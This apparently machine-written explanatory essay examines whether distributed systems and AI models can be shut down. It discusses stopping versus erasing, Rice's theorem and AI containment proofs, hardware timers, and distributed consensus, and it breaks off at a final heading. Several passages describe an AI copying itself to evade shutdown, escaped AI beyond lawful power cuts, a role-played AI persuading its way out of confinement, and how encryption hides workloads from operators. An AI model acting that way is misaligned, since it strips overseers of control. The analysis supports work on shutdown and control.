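# Whether a distributed computing system can be shut down when its software is separate from its hardware

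## The argument that switching off a machine does not switch off its software

A distributed computing system is a group of computers that share one task over a network. Search engines, card-payment systems and the services through which people use AI models all work this way, and each may use machines in several buildings or countries. A familiar argument is that nobody can switch such a system off because its software is separate from its hardware. On this view, cutting the power to a computer leaves the software intact, hardware cannot detect what its software is doing, and a system with copies in many places has no single power supply to cut off.

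The argument appears most often in writing about AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), an article on international law, argues that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, could in theory spread copies of its code across the internet. Nobody could then switch it off, because "there is no central switch to flip". The article compares this to a computer virus and calls the belief that people could simply unplug the machine naïve. But online shops and payroll services can also have software that is separate from their hardware and runs in many copies, and companies close them down all the time. The argument is therefore either wrong or makes a narrower claim than it seems to.

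### A document editor on one machine and on a hundred

A document editor on a laptop, for example, is a program, a set of stored instructions and data that anyone can copy exactly. It is kept in storage, the disk or chip that holds its contents without power. When the user opens the editor, the laptop copies the instructions into working memory, which is faster but loses its contents when the power is cut, and starts carrying them out. A process is a program running on a particular machine, together with what it has in working memory.

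When the battery dies, the process ends and the user loses whatever they typed since the last save, along with the undo history and the cursor position. The editor and the last saved version of the document remain on the disk. When the power comes back, the laptop starts a new process from the same program. If the laptop never works again, the user can install the same editor on another one.

Suppose next that a company offers this editor through a web browser and serves it from a hundred machines. Each machine runs its own process from the same program. Engineers call each running copy a replica, and they keep several so that the service survives the loss of any one. When one machine loses power, its process ends just as the laptop's did. The few people whose typing it was handling may lose a sentence. Everyone else notices nothing, because their requests go to the other ninety-nine. If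 all hundred machines lose power, the service is down, but the program is still stored on their disks and probably in the company's archive.

AI models fit the same description. The program consists mainly of weights, the numbers learned in training, which engineers store as files. The process is the model running on particular chips to answer particular requests. A power cut destroys any unfinished answer but leaves the stored files intact.

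### The argument step by step

Set out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion, and a different kind of evidence bears on each.

1. A program is not the machine it runs on. The evidence here is the way engineers design processors, and the everyday fact that people copy files from one computer to another.
2. Switching off a machine ends a process and leaves the program. The editor shows as much. How far the surviving program matters depends on what a new copy needs before it can run, which for a large AI model includes a good deal of specialised hardware.
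3. Hardware does not know what its software is doing. "Know" is a figure of speech: the premise means that nothing in a processor's circuits tells a harmful program from a harmless one. Mathematical proofs bear on this, chiefly Rice's theorem, which limits what any general procedure can decide about a program's behaviour. So do experiments in which researchers try to infer a machine's work from outward signs such as its power draw.
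4. Modern systems run as many copies on many machines. The record of large online services bears on this, including their habit of restarting failed copies automatically, and so do the facts about where companies host AI models.
5. Therefore nobody can shut such systems down. Proofs about stopping many machines at once test this step. So do the histories of attempts to stop worms (programs that spread themselves from computer to computer), the AI systems that companies stopped or withdrew in 2026, and studies of cutting power or building in a switch.

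The conclusion does not follow, because all four premises could be true and someone could still switch off all hundred machines. The company that runs the editor has a list of them, pays for their electricity and employs people with keys to the building. To conclude from the number of copies that nobody can shut the program down, the argument must also assume either that nobody can find and reach all the machines, or that nobody can prevent someone from starting the program again elsewhere.

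That unstated premise is true of some systems and false of others. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) rates the shutdown of an AI system contained in data centres as "relatively technically straightforward", but leaves open whether it is technically feasible to shut down a system that has spread widely over personal computers. The software is equally separate from the hardware in both cases, but the cases differ in whether anyone can locate the machines. An IP address, the number that identifies a computer on a network, may lead investigators to a data centre. Copies scattered over home computers or over a botnet, a collection of machines that an intruder controls remotely, may be effectively impossible to trace.

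### Why software outlives a machine

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the neural-network research behind current AI, made a well-known modern version of the claim that a program is not its machine. *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), in a passage quoted in Kleiner's *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024), contrasts ordinary software with what Hinton named "mortal" computation. The same ordinary program or weights can run on a different physical copy of the hardware, so Hinton writes that "The knowledge does not die when the hardware dies." A mortal computation would instead run on a device that learns a task by exploiting the peculiarities of its own circuits, such as large and unknown variations in how its parts connect. The weights it learns would be useless on any other device, so when the device fails, the computation "dies with the hardware".

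Kleiner attributes the portability of ordinary software to the instruction set architecture that every processor has, which specifies all the operations the processor can carry out. Programmers and their tools write for that specification rather than for the wiring underneath. The same program will therefore run on any two processors that implement the same instruction set, even if they differ in size, speed and internal design. On this basis, Kleiner defines a computation as immortal if it can be built from some class of reference computations by putting them in order and feeding the results of some into others, and as mortal if there is no such class.

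The definition counts against the argument that nobody can shut software down, because a system can run an immortal computation only if it can carry out that computation's reference operations. "Immortal" software does not depend on any particular machine, but it still needs a suitable one to run. A copy of the editor on a disk in a drawer does nothing, and neither does a file of weights with no chips to run on.

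Software need not be portable. *Mortal Computation* (2023) notes that machine-learning algorithms rely on the separation of software from hardware because their designers built them with it in mind, and suggests that human-level general AI may need computation that cannot be separated from its physical medium. Destroying such a system's hardware would destroy what it had learned, so the argument's first premise would be false for that system. The AI models now in commercial use are portable.

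Philosophers have argued for decades about what sort of thing software is. James Moor held in 1978 that the line between software and hardware is practical and depends on what a given person can change. Nurbay Irmak argued in 2012 that software is an abstract artifact, which people create but which is not identical with any disk, printed listing or run. If software is abstract, cutting the power does not affect it, but only running processes can answer requests or send messages. If software is physical, it consists of all its copies, and switching off one machine leaves the others. On either view, stopping the software requires dealing with the machines that are running it, and preventing its return also requires dealing with the stored copies.

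### Three things that "off" can mean

A system is stopped when none of its processes are running anywhere. It is kept stopped when, also, no person or other program will start it again. It is erased when no stored copy remains that anyone could start it from.

Let R(t) be the number of the system's processes running at time t, and C(t) the number of usable copies of its program, including those in working memory. The system is stopped at t if R(t) = 0, kept stopped from t onward if R(s) = 0 for every s ≥ t, and erased at t if C(t) = 0. A running process normally has its program in working memory, where someone could save it back to a disk, so erasing a system means stopping it too. Once no copies are left, the system stays stopped unless somebody writes or trains it again. But a system can stay stopped without being erased. For example, a company can retire a program and keep a copy in its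 archive for thirty years without ever running it again.

| What happens to the editor | Stopped? | Kept stopped? | Erased? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laptop loses power | Yes | Only until someone turns it on | No |
| One of the hundred machines loses power | No | No | No |
| All hundred machines lose power | Yes | Only until the power returns or the company starts it elsewhere | No |
| The company closes the service and archives the program | Yes | For as long as everyone with a copy leaves it alone | No |
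| Everyone who has a copy deletes it | Yes, once the last process ends | Yes, unless someone writes it again | Yes |

Much of the argument's force comes from switching between these meanings. "Switching off a machine leaves the program" is a statement about C: the copy in working memory is lost, but the stored copies remain, so C stays above zero. "Nobody can shut the system down" sounds like a statement about R. If a sceptic objects that a power cut would stop every process, the usual answer is that the program still exists, which is true but concerns erasure. If the sceptic then proposes deleting the program, the answer is that somebody may have kept a copy, which is also true and usually impossible to disprove. Together, these answers make a system that is hard to erase look like one that nobody can stop, and the same reasoning would imply that no discontinued video game has ever been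 switched off.

People who think the matter is simple make the opposite mistake when they point to a breaker. It shows that someone can stop the processes behind it, but not whether those processes will stay stopped. Legal texts can have the same gap. The passage of the European Union's AI Act that Druzin and colleagues quote requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to halt it in a safe state, through a "stop" button or something similar, but it does not mention stored copies.

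Most real disputes concern the middle condition, being kept stopped. It is the hardest to verify because nobody can observe on the day of a shutdown that a system will never run again. But people can establish who has copies, what hardware those people would need, whether they want to use it, and whether any automatic restarting software is still running.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of research directions, Critch and Krueger (2020) ask what precisely it means to shut down an AI system that can send a copy of its source code to another AI system before anyone turns it off. They leave the question open. They warn that suspending activity and cutting power might work on many simple AI systems but then fail on one that builds and starts copies of itself beforehand.

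Part of the question can be answered by distinguishing a stopped system from an erased one. Turning off the sending machine ends its own process, but the system is still running if the receiving machine has already started the copy. If the copy lies unused on the receiver's disk, the system is stopped but not erased, and whether it stays stopped depends on who controls the receiver. (For a present-day AI model, the copy would have to include the weights, since the source code alone describes an untrained network.) What counts as the system remains an open question. If the receiver has merged some of the sender's code into its own, or runs an altered version, there may be no definite answer to whether the original is still running, and whoever orders the shutdown has to decide which derived versions the order covers.

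Stopping most of a system can also be worse than stopping none of it. If a shutdown order reaches most of a group of cooperating AI systems but misses a few, those few keep acting in conditions nobody designed them for. Critch and Krueger compare this to a pilot taking off, which is normally safe, but not while air traffic controllers around the world are on strike.

### What makes a system hard to unplug

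Portable software is only one reason why a system might be hard to switch off, and probably not the most important. Six properties can each make a system hard to switch off, and a system can have any of them, to any degree, without the others. It may gain power too fast for anyone to react. Its growing power, or the harm it does, may go unnoticed. It may have redundancy, because engineers design out single points of failure, and people who later want to stop the system must then find and act on every point. Things that people value may depend on it. It may have defences, such as weapons, hacking tools, legal protection or public sympathy. And it may expand, by copying itself or by growing, often imperceptibly at first and then very quickly.

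Of these, only redundancy and expansion have much to do with the separation of software from hardware. The rest could apply to a system that ran on one irreplaceable machine. If all of a country's payments went through a single mainframe, switching it off on a working day would be extremely hard, even if the breaker were in plain view and no other copy of the program existed. Whether an AI system would have a motive to use its defences or copy itself is a separate question from whether anyone could stop it.

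*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that growing reliance on AI could make shutdown disruptive or even impossible, and that devoted users might resist it, much as people with a stake in Bitcoin keep it going. If this forecast about human behaviour is right, the difficulty would mainly be in keeping a system stopped, because users who can restart the program don't need to prevent a shutdown.

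Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) challenge the inference from "distributed" to "unstoppable" in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how safeguards against AI catastrophe might fail. They argue that shutdown works when people identify the danger in time, when it lies in components they can reach, and when interrupting those components does not create a bigger hazard. They also distinguish stopping a component from stopping the activity it is part of. An AI deployment may consist of several instances whose outputs feed other automated systems, and stopping one instance ends the whole activity only if the rest depend on it or somebody can interrupt them too. An organisation may also keep its legal authority and physical access but still find a shutdown very difficult because it has no other way of doing the work.

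Even so, they hold that distribution does not make a network inherently uncontrollable. Operators can isolate parts of it from one another, decide who may authorise a shutdown, monitor what is running and prepare shutdown procedures that cover the whole network. The analysis is conceptual, and they report no trial of such measures. But they are answering a claim that shutdown is impossible, so they need only describe a distributed system that its operators could stop. Evidence would be needed to establish how many actual systems fit that description.

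Another reply is that shutdown can mean withdrawing a system's authority. A bank that uses an AI model to assess loans can stop acting on its output, cancel its accounts and passwords, and go back to the previous version. The model may still be running somewhere, but it no longer decides who gets a loan. Critch and Krueger suggest a similar definition, in which a system is shut down when it is "no longer exerting control over the environment". By that definition, a process cut off from every account, network and instrument is shut down even while it is running. They point out that a sudden end to control can be dangerous, as with a self-driving car or an aircraft, so they treat shutdown as one case of handoff, the safe transfer of control to a person or another system. Withdrawing authority works to the extent that a system needs permission to have its effects, so it does little about software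 that breaks into other computers or acts through people it has persuaded or paid.

One reply to this argument is that every process runs on a physical machine, and cutting that machine's power stops the process. The operator of a server in a data centre can close the session, order a shutdown through the hosting company's web page, send the order through the server's management interface (a separate control channel that can work when the main system does not respond), or walk in and open the breaker. However, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could swiftly and lawfully stop an escaped AI system by cutting its power.

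Each of these steps depends less on software than the one before, but is also less precise. Closing a session ends one process, but it works only if the machine's software responds correctly. The management interface bypasses that software but contains its own code, which an intruder might corrupt. A breaker needs no software, but it halts everything behind it, including other users' programs. Using the breaker is a total stop, which halts everything on a machine or site, whereas a selective stop halts one program and leaves the others running. The premise that hardware has no information about what its software is doing does not rule out a total stop, because an operator can cut a machine's power without knowing what it is running. The premise matters when an operator wants to stop one program among thousands and keep a hospital's records online, since the operator must then be able to tell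 the two apart.

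## What can be proved about hardware knowing what software does

A processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, carries it out and moves on to the following one, unless the instruction is a jump to another address. Each instruction is a number, and the circuits respond to each number in a fixed way, for example by adding two values or copying a value to another address. The programmer's reason for including an instruction doesn't affect how the processor carries it out.

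In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. He showed that one such machine, a universal Turing machine, can take a description of any other Turing machine, together with that machine's input, and produce the same output. Ordinary computers are universal in the same sense, apart from their limited memory, so a company can buy a hundred identical machines and decide later whether they will serve a document editor or run a payroll. The engineers who designed the circuits could not build in the purpose of every program, because most of the programs did not exist yet.

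The instructions do not reveal a purpose either. These four steps encrypt a file:

1. Read the next byte of the file.
2. Combine it with the next byte of a secret key.
3. Write the result over the original byte.
4. If any bytes remain, go back to step 1.

A doctor may encrypt her patients' records before taking a laptop abroad to protect them, while an intruder may encrypt the records on a hospital's server to hold them for ransom. Both run the same instructions, possibly on the same files. The cases differ in who has the key and whether the hospital agreed, and neither fact is recorded in the processor. Even a complete account of what a program computes may therefore not show whether it is harmful. The mathematical results concern the seemingly easier question of what a program computes, and they show that no general method can answer even that.

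### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine, from the text of a program and an input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Turing proved that no single program can do this correctly for every program and input. Running the program settles the question only if it finishes, because a program that is still running might finish later.

The proof starts by supposing that somebody has written such a program, H. Given the text of a program P and an input x, H always finishes and correctly outputs either "halts" or "runs forever". Anyone with H could then write another program, D, which takes the text of a program P, uses H to find out what P would do if given its own text as input, and does the opposite. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops. Now give D its own text:

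D(D) halts if and only if H(D, D) = "runs forever".

H is therefore wrong about D whichever answer it gives, so H cannot exist. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares H to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will ever have a sequel. An author who looks up his own entry and then does the opposite makes the catalogue wrong.

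Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 from halting to other properties of programs. A property is semantic if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem is that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) states the theorem in terms of partial computable functions, which are the input-output rules that programs can follow, including rules that give no output for some inputs. If P is a set containing some but not all of these functions, no algorithm can decide which programs compute a function in P.

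Even a property as simple as adding one to a number, an example given in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), can't be checked for in every program. No procedure can examine all possible programs and pick out those that add one. For any program M and input i, we can write a new program that receives a number n, runs M on i, discards the result and outputs n + 1. If M halts on i, the new program adds one to every number. Otherwise, it never outputs anything. A procedure that recognised every program that adds one would therefore determine whether M halts on i, and Turing proved that no procedure can do that for every M and i.

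The general proof is nearly the same, except that instead of outputting n + 1, the new program behaves like some program that has the property in question. This works if a program that never outputs anything lacks the property. If such a program has the property, the proof uses the opposite property, because a method for deciding one also decides the other.

### What the theorems leave open

Together, the two theorems show that no procedure can always finish and give a correct yes or no about behaviour for every program. Checking becomes possible if any of these requirements is relaxed. A checker that may answer "don't know" can be right whenever it answers yes or no, and an operator can refuse to run any program it doesn't approve, though this will block some harmless programs. Rice's theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text rather than its behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita gives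 the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which can be settled by counting. Whether a program halts within a million steps is also decidable, by running it for that many steps.

People can also write programs that are easy to check. Melo and colleagues point out that a neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes, because each layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic. If its input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and a checker could in principle try them all. This is impossible in practice, since even a line of forty characters takes 320 bits and so has about 2 × 10^96 possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to check each output as it appears and replace any that fails with a harmless default. This filter works without predicting how the network as a whole will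 behave, but someone must write a test for acceptable outputs, which they regard as the main difficulty.

Strictly speaking, neither theorem applies to a real computer, because its memory is finite. A machine with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states. If it receives no new input and has not halted after 2^M steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. But for one million bits, about an eighth of a megabyte, 2^M has over 300,000 digits. Melo and colleagues accept that checking a computer this way would take a far larger computer, which would need an even larger one to check it.

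Gumbau Mezquita objects that finiteness helps only with one fixed system at a time. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can list all the statements of first-order logic, a standard formal language, that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no checker can give a guarantee covering every finite configuration that a self-modifying AI might turn itself into. This is a good objection to certifying such a system once and then trusting the certificate. It is weaker against a limit imposed from outside, because a step counter that the system cannot alter keeps counting however the system changes.

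### What an operator can see from underneath

There are two practical barriers in addition to the theorems. Cloud companies usually use a program called a hypervisor to divide each physical machine into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. The hypervisor handles memory in pages, which are blocks of a few thousand bytes, and storage in numbered disk blocks. When the document editor saves a letter, the hypervisor registers that a virtual machine has written to certain blocks. The operating system records in its own tables that those blocks are a letter, which user it belongs to and that an editor wrote it. Peter Chen and Brian Noble called this difference a semantic gap in a 2001 paper, which proposed running security services such as intrusion detection beneath the operating system.

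The semantic gap is an engineering problem, and engineers can often bridge it. If they know how a particular operating system arranges its tables, they can write a tool that reads the raw pages and reconstructs the list of running processes. But the tool depends on those tables being accurate, and an intruder who controls the operating system can change them.

Encryption is harder to overcome. With homomorphic encryption, a computer can work on data that it has no key to read. In a toy version for addition, a customer hides 20 and 30 by adding secret numbers to them, say 1,000 and 5,000, and sends the server 1,020 and 5,030. The server returns 6,050, and the customer subtracts 6,000 to get 50. In 2009 Craig Gentry published the first scheme that allows unlimited additions and multiplications on encrypted values, which is enough for any computation of a fixed length. Since a universal machine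 treats programs as data, the customer can encrypt the program too, and the operator then learns little beyond how much computing the program takes.

This is much slower than ordinary computing. Cloud companies offer a faster alternative in which the processor keeps a customer's memory encrypted and decrypts it only inside the chip, so the hypervisor can read only encrypted pages. Experiments are needed to determine how much an operator can still infer from outward signs such as power draw.

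### Proofs that nobody can contain an AI

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known application of these theorems to AI. It describes a hypothetical machine running a program R, which receives a description D of the state of the world and acts on the world through its output. The paper defines the machine as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise.

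Alfonseca and colleagues' proof uses three functions. Harm(R, D) returns "true" if running program R on input D would harm people and "false" otherwise. Control(R, D) calls Harm, then blocks R if the result is "true" and lets it run otherwise. HaltHarm(T, I) runs a Turing machine T on an input I and takes an action that harms people if T halts. T is isolated from the world and cannot do harm itself, so HaltHarm harms people exactly when T halts on I. Anyone with a Harm function that worked for every program could therefore use it on HaltHarm to solve the halting problem. Because the halting problem is unsolvable, no such function exists, and Control cannot work without it. The argument is the same as in the proof about adding one, with a harmful action in place of the addition. To apply it to AI, they assume that a superintelligent machine could simulate any Turing machine and could take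 at least one harmful action.

The mathematics is sound, but much depends on the second half of their definition, which requires the strategy to let the machine act when it is harmless. A Control function that blocks everything takes one line to write and lets no harm through, and it fails their test only because it also blocks harmless programs. They object that cutting an AI off completely would forgo its benefits. That is a reason not to do it, but it does not make it impossible. Their theorem rules out a perfect selective stop, and they accept that an imperfect one might achieve an arbitrarily small error rate.

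*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, argues that a limit on what can be proved about all programs need not apply to a particular one. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, engineers routinely predict some of what a specific program will do, and researchers have formally verified an operating system. CSER adds that designers need not build an AI that runs arbitrary programs as part of its work. That is less reassuring now that companies sell AI systems that write and run code. Whoever deploys such a system can still limit how long each run lasts and what it can access.

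CSER concedes that a particular program may be very hard to predict in practice. Alfonseca and colleagues had made the same point with busy beavers, the Turing machines that, among those with a given number of states, leave the most symbols on an initially blank tape before halting. The leading five-state machine ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others of that size looked as if they would run forever, though nobody had proved it. It took decades to determine which of these tiny programs halt, but in 2024 an online collaboration settled every remaining case with a computer-checked proof.

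In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) agrees that Rice's theorem applies to containment as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, which considers only a machine's outputs, but questions whether it applies to broader definitions. A machine could write a secret into its working memory, erase it and then output something innocuous, and anyone watching the memory would learn the secret. If containment must prevent this too, it depends on how the machine computes, which Rice's theorem does not cover. Fox still expects containment to be undecidable, partly because of role-playing experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a confined AI and persuaded the other player to release him in three cases out of five. Those results are evidence about how people respond to persuasion, and their relevance to decidability is unclear.

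Forrest Landry, a philosopher who believes that general AI would end all life on Earth, argues from Rice's theorem that predicting what an AI system will do is impossible even in principle. In a podcast interview (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of EP 181*), he gives the example of a message from an alien civilisation. A security analyst must check that the message is safe before reading it, much as a virus scanner checks a document. Landry treats the message and the analyst's test as programs, and he says it follows from the theorem that no test can establish safety for an arbitrary message.

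Rice's theorem supports Landry's claim about arbitrary messages, but his conclusion about AI goes further. The theorem rules out a test that works for every message, but it does not rule out tests that work for some messages or for a particular AI system. Virus scanners miss some viruses and flag some harmless files, but people still find them useful. The analyst can also leave the message unread, which requires no test. Landry also cites physical limits on measurement and prediction, and argues that competition and feedback between machines and their surroundings would push AI away from human interests, but those arguments need separate evidence.

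Sawsan Haider also uses the halting problem to argue that complete control of advanced AI is unattainable, but defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. By that definition, someone who could switch off a machine at any moment would still lack complete control of it.

### A timer that stops programs nobody understands

Engineers put watchdog timers in cars, spacecraft and industrial equipment. The usual kind restarts a computer if its program fails to send a regular signal. A simpler version could stop every program by using a separate circuit that counts clock ticks and cuts the processor's power when the count reaches N. If the clock ticks a billion times a second, N = 3.6 × 10^12 limits every program to one hour.

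Suppose a hardware timer stops any program still running at tick N, one hour after it starts. Let T be the tick at which the program would finish if left alone, with T infinite if it would run forever. The program then stops at tick min(T, N), which is never later than N. A ten-minute payroll run finishes normally, while a program that counts upwards forever stops after an hour. The timer also stops a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, unless the program finds one first. Whether such a number exists has been an open question since 1742, so nobody knows whether that program would ever halt by itself, and stopping it after an hour doesn't settle the question. This doesn't conflict with Turing's proof, because the halting problem is about predicting what a program would do if left alone, and the timer interrupts the program.

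Software that runs language models already includes something similar. A language model produces text piece by piece until it generates an end marker, and nothing guarantees that it ever will. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, an earlier version of their article, that the software therefore forces a stop after a fixed number of steps. If someone puts the model inside an outer loop so that it acts repeatedly as an agent, this limit no longer guarantees that the whole process stops, but a single step limit covering the entire loop does.

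The guarantee depends on a few physical conditions, none of which requires knowing what the program computes. The program must be unable to reset the counter or stop it from cutting the power, so a count kept in memory that the program can write to is not enough. The counter also affects only the machine it is wired to. If that machine restarts and loads the same program, the shutdown was only temporary.

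Ignorance matters more for some other orders that an operator might give:

| Order | What the mechanism has to detect | Possible for every program? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop everything on this machine now | Nothing | Yes |
| Stop everything on this machine after N ticks | The number of ticks | Yes |
| Stop process 4021 and leave the rest | Which process has that number | Yes, if the operating system's records are accurate |
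| Stop every program that would cause harm and leave the rest | The future behaviour of each program | No |

Stopping process 4021 is a selective stop that requires only a correct label, not an understanding of the program. Operating systems number their processes, and cloud companies record which account started each virtual machine. Labels fail when a program runs inside another process or under a stolen account. An operator must then recognise the program by its text or behaviour, which the semantic gap and encryption can make difficult. Rice's theorem applies directly only when the order describes behaviour, as in the last row.

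Choosing when to stop a program raises the same difficulty. Suppose the program would deliver something useful at tick u and do harm at tick h. A timer that stops it after tick N permits the useful result and prevents the harm only if u ≤ N < h. If the harm would come first, no setting works. If it would come later, choosing N still requires some idea of h, and Alfonseca and colleagues proved that whether an arbitrary program has such a tick is undecidable.

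The hospital's encryption program shows how guessing can fail. Suppose the nightly backup, which encrypts the hospital's files, takes forty minutes, and an intruder running the same instructions needs ten minutes to lock the patient records. A one-hour timer lets both finish. A five-minute timer saves about half the records but also stops every backup before it finishes. The hospital's engineers could instead use a short timer that someone must keep renewing, known as a lease, so that the machine stops by default. Someone would still have to decide each time whether to renew it, and would learn from the timer only how long the program had been running.

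## What can be proved about stopping many machines at once

A timer wired into one machine stops only that machine. A company that runs a document editor on a hundred machines would normally shut it down by sending each machine an order over a network, and networks lose and delay messages. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have proved results about what machines can achieve together under those conditions. Stopping a distributed system often doesn't require what these results prove impossible, and an operator can sometimes set up the system so that their assumptions don't hold. Even the results that sound like proofs that nobody can stop a distributed system therefore don't always prevent a shutdown.

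### Two generals and a stop order

Two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack at the same time, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends word to attack at dawn, but he won't attack until he is sure B has the message, so B sends an acknowledgement. B won't attack until he is sure the acknowledgement has arrived, so A must acknowledge that too.

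*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) proves that no number of acknowledgements can guarantee that two generals attack together. Suppose a plan works once k + 1 messages have got through. The general who sends the last one attacks without finding out whether it arrived. Because the plan guarantees that nobody attacks alone, the other general must attack even if the last message never reaches him, so k messages would have been enough. Repeating this argument removes every message, which means the generals would attack without having communicated at all. But the problem assumes that they won't attack unless some message gets through, so no such plan exists.

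The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. (A machine "knows" a fact, in the technical sense used here, if the fact is true in every course of events that fits the machine's own record.) A guaranteed joint attack requires every level of this series, and each message that arrives adds at most one level.

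Two machines that must stop together face the same problem as the generals who must attack together. If the network may lose messages, no exchange of messages can guarantee that they will stop together. Halpern and Moses show that no exchange can even guarantee that if one machine stops, the other eventually will. They add that a protocol can make this highly probable, given suitable assumptions about how often messages get through.

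But an operator can close the editor without the guarantee the generals need. A general waits for confirmation because attacking alone would be a disaster, whereas a machine that serves the editor can stop as soon as it receives the order, whatever the others are doing. If the order reaches only ninety-nine of the hundred machines, those ninety-nine still stop.

The proof also depends on what happens when no message arrives. A lost message prevents the attack because the generals stay in camp unless they hear otherwise, but it helps to stop machines that are set to stop whenever they hear nothing. A shared clock also lets machines coordinate without messages. Halpern and Moses point out that if everyone shares a clock, at 5 o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is 5 o'clock, even if no messages get through. Two machines that share a clock and have a standing instruction to stop at 5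 will therefore stop together.

Uncertain delays cause a milder form of the problem. Suppose the network never loses a message but delivers it either at once or after ε seconds. Without a shared clock, the sender must wait ε seconds to be sure the message has arrived, and each further level of knowledge takes another ε seconds, so the machines never reach common knowledge. But if a broadcast reaches every machine between L and L + ε seconds after the operator sends it, the machines can all act within ε seconds of one another, and a gap of half a second is acceptable for closing an editor.

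### Why silence does not show that a machine has stopped

Suppose ninety-nine machines reply that they are stopping and the hundredth doesn't reply. It may have lost power last week, or it may have stopped after sending a reply that was lost. Or it may be overloaded and still serving the editor, with the order to stop unread.

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that this uncertainty can keep processes from reaching agreement. In the consensus problem, each of several processes starts with a 0 or a 1, and all those that reach a decision must choose the same value. Databases face a version of it when several machines must either all record a payment or all discard it. The proof assumes that the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, but may take any length of time to do so. The processes may run at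 any speed and have no synchronised clocks, so they cannot use time-outs. Under those conditions, if even one process may die without warning, no protocol can guarantee that the others will ever decide.

The proof concerns situations in which both decisions are still possible. Every protocol has at least one such starting point, and from any such situation, some order of message delivery leads to another. The processes can therefore continue forever without deciding. They cannot ignore a process that has stopped sending messages, because it may be slow rather than crashed and may reach the opposite decision.

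This doesn't prevent an operator from stopping the hundredth machine, since each machine can obey a stop order without agreeing on anything with the others. But in a network without time limits, neither the operator nor the other machines can tell from silence whether a process has died or is running slowly. Fischer and colleagues say that their result doesn't make such problems unsolvable in practice, and they call for models with more realistic assumptions about timing.

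Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), give each process a failure detector, which keeps a fallible list of processes it suspects have crashed. Most failure detectors use time-outs. Every machine regularly sends the others a message to show that it is alive. If machine p hears nothing from machine q within a set time, p adds q to its list. If a message from q arrives later, p removes q from the list and allows it more time in future. Chandra and Toueg prove that processes can reach consensus even with detectors that never stop making mistakes, provided that a majority of the processes keep working, each crashed process is eventually suspected for good by some working process, and at least one working process is eventually free of suspicion.

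A false suspicion only delays the decision in consensus, but in a shutdown it can lead an operator who treats suspicion as proof to announce that the editor has closed while a machine is still serving it. Longer time-outs make this mistake less likely, but they rule it out only if there is a known limit on how slow a working machine and its network can be.

If one machine suspects that another has stopped, then sends it a query and receives an answer, the suspicion was wrong. A machine cannot send a message proving that it has stopped, because a stopped machine sends nothing. At most, it can report beforehand that it is about to stop. Proof has to come from something that is still working, such as a meter on the power cable or a technician in front of the rack.

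### Detecting that a shared computation has ended

It is also hard to tell when machines that pass work to each other have all finished. Suppose an operator stops accepting new documents for conversion and wants to know when two machines, A and B, have finished the existing ones. The operator checks A, which reports that it is idle. B then sends A one last document and becomes idle itself. When the operator checks B, it also reports that it is idle. Both reports were correct, but A is working again. Even checking both machines at the same instant could fail, because the document might be travelling between them. Mittal, Venkatesan and Peri therefore count a computation as terminated only when all its processes are passive and all its channels are empty.

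Dijkstra and Scholten (1979) devised a way to detect when work spread across many machines has finished. One machine starts the work by sending out jobs, and any machine that receives a job may send further jobs to others. Each machine must eventually answer every job it receives, replying to the machine that sent it. It counts the jobs it has received but not yet answered, and the jobs it has sent that are still unanswered. It may answer all but one of its jobs at any time. It answers the last one, which came from the machine that first drew it into the work, only when it has nothing more to send and every job it sent has been answered.

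Suppose the starting machine sends a job to A, A sends one to B, and B sends one to C. Even when A's own part is finished, A cannot give the starting machine its final answer until B has answered A, and B must first wait for C's answer. The sender's D includes each job from the moment it is sent, so jobs in transit are counted. Dijkstra and Scholten prove that the starting machine's D falls to zero within a limited number of steps after the work ends, and not before.

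This method works only if every machine follows the rules. If a machine crashes before sending a required answer, the starting machine waits forever, but it doesn't wrongly report that all work has stopped. It does make that error if a machine sends its final answer and then keeps working. The method also can't detect copies of the software that never took part in the counting. It therefore suits a company closing its own service, but is of little use against an intruder's software.

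### The arithmetic of a broadcast stop

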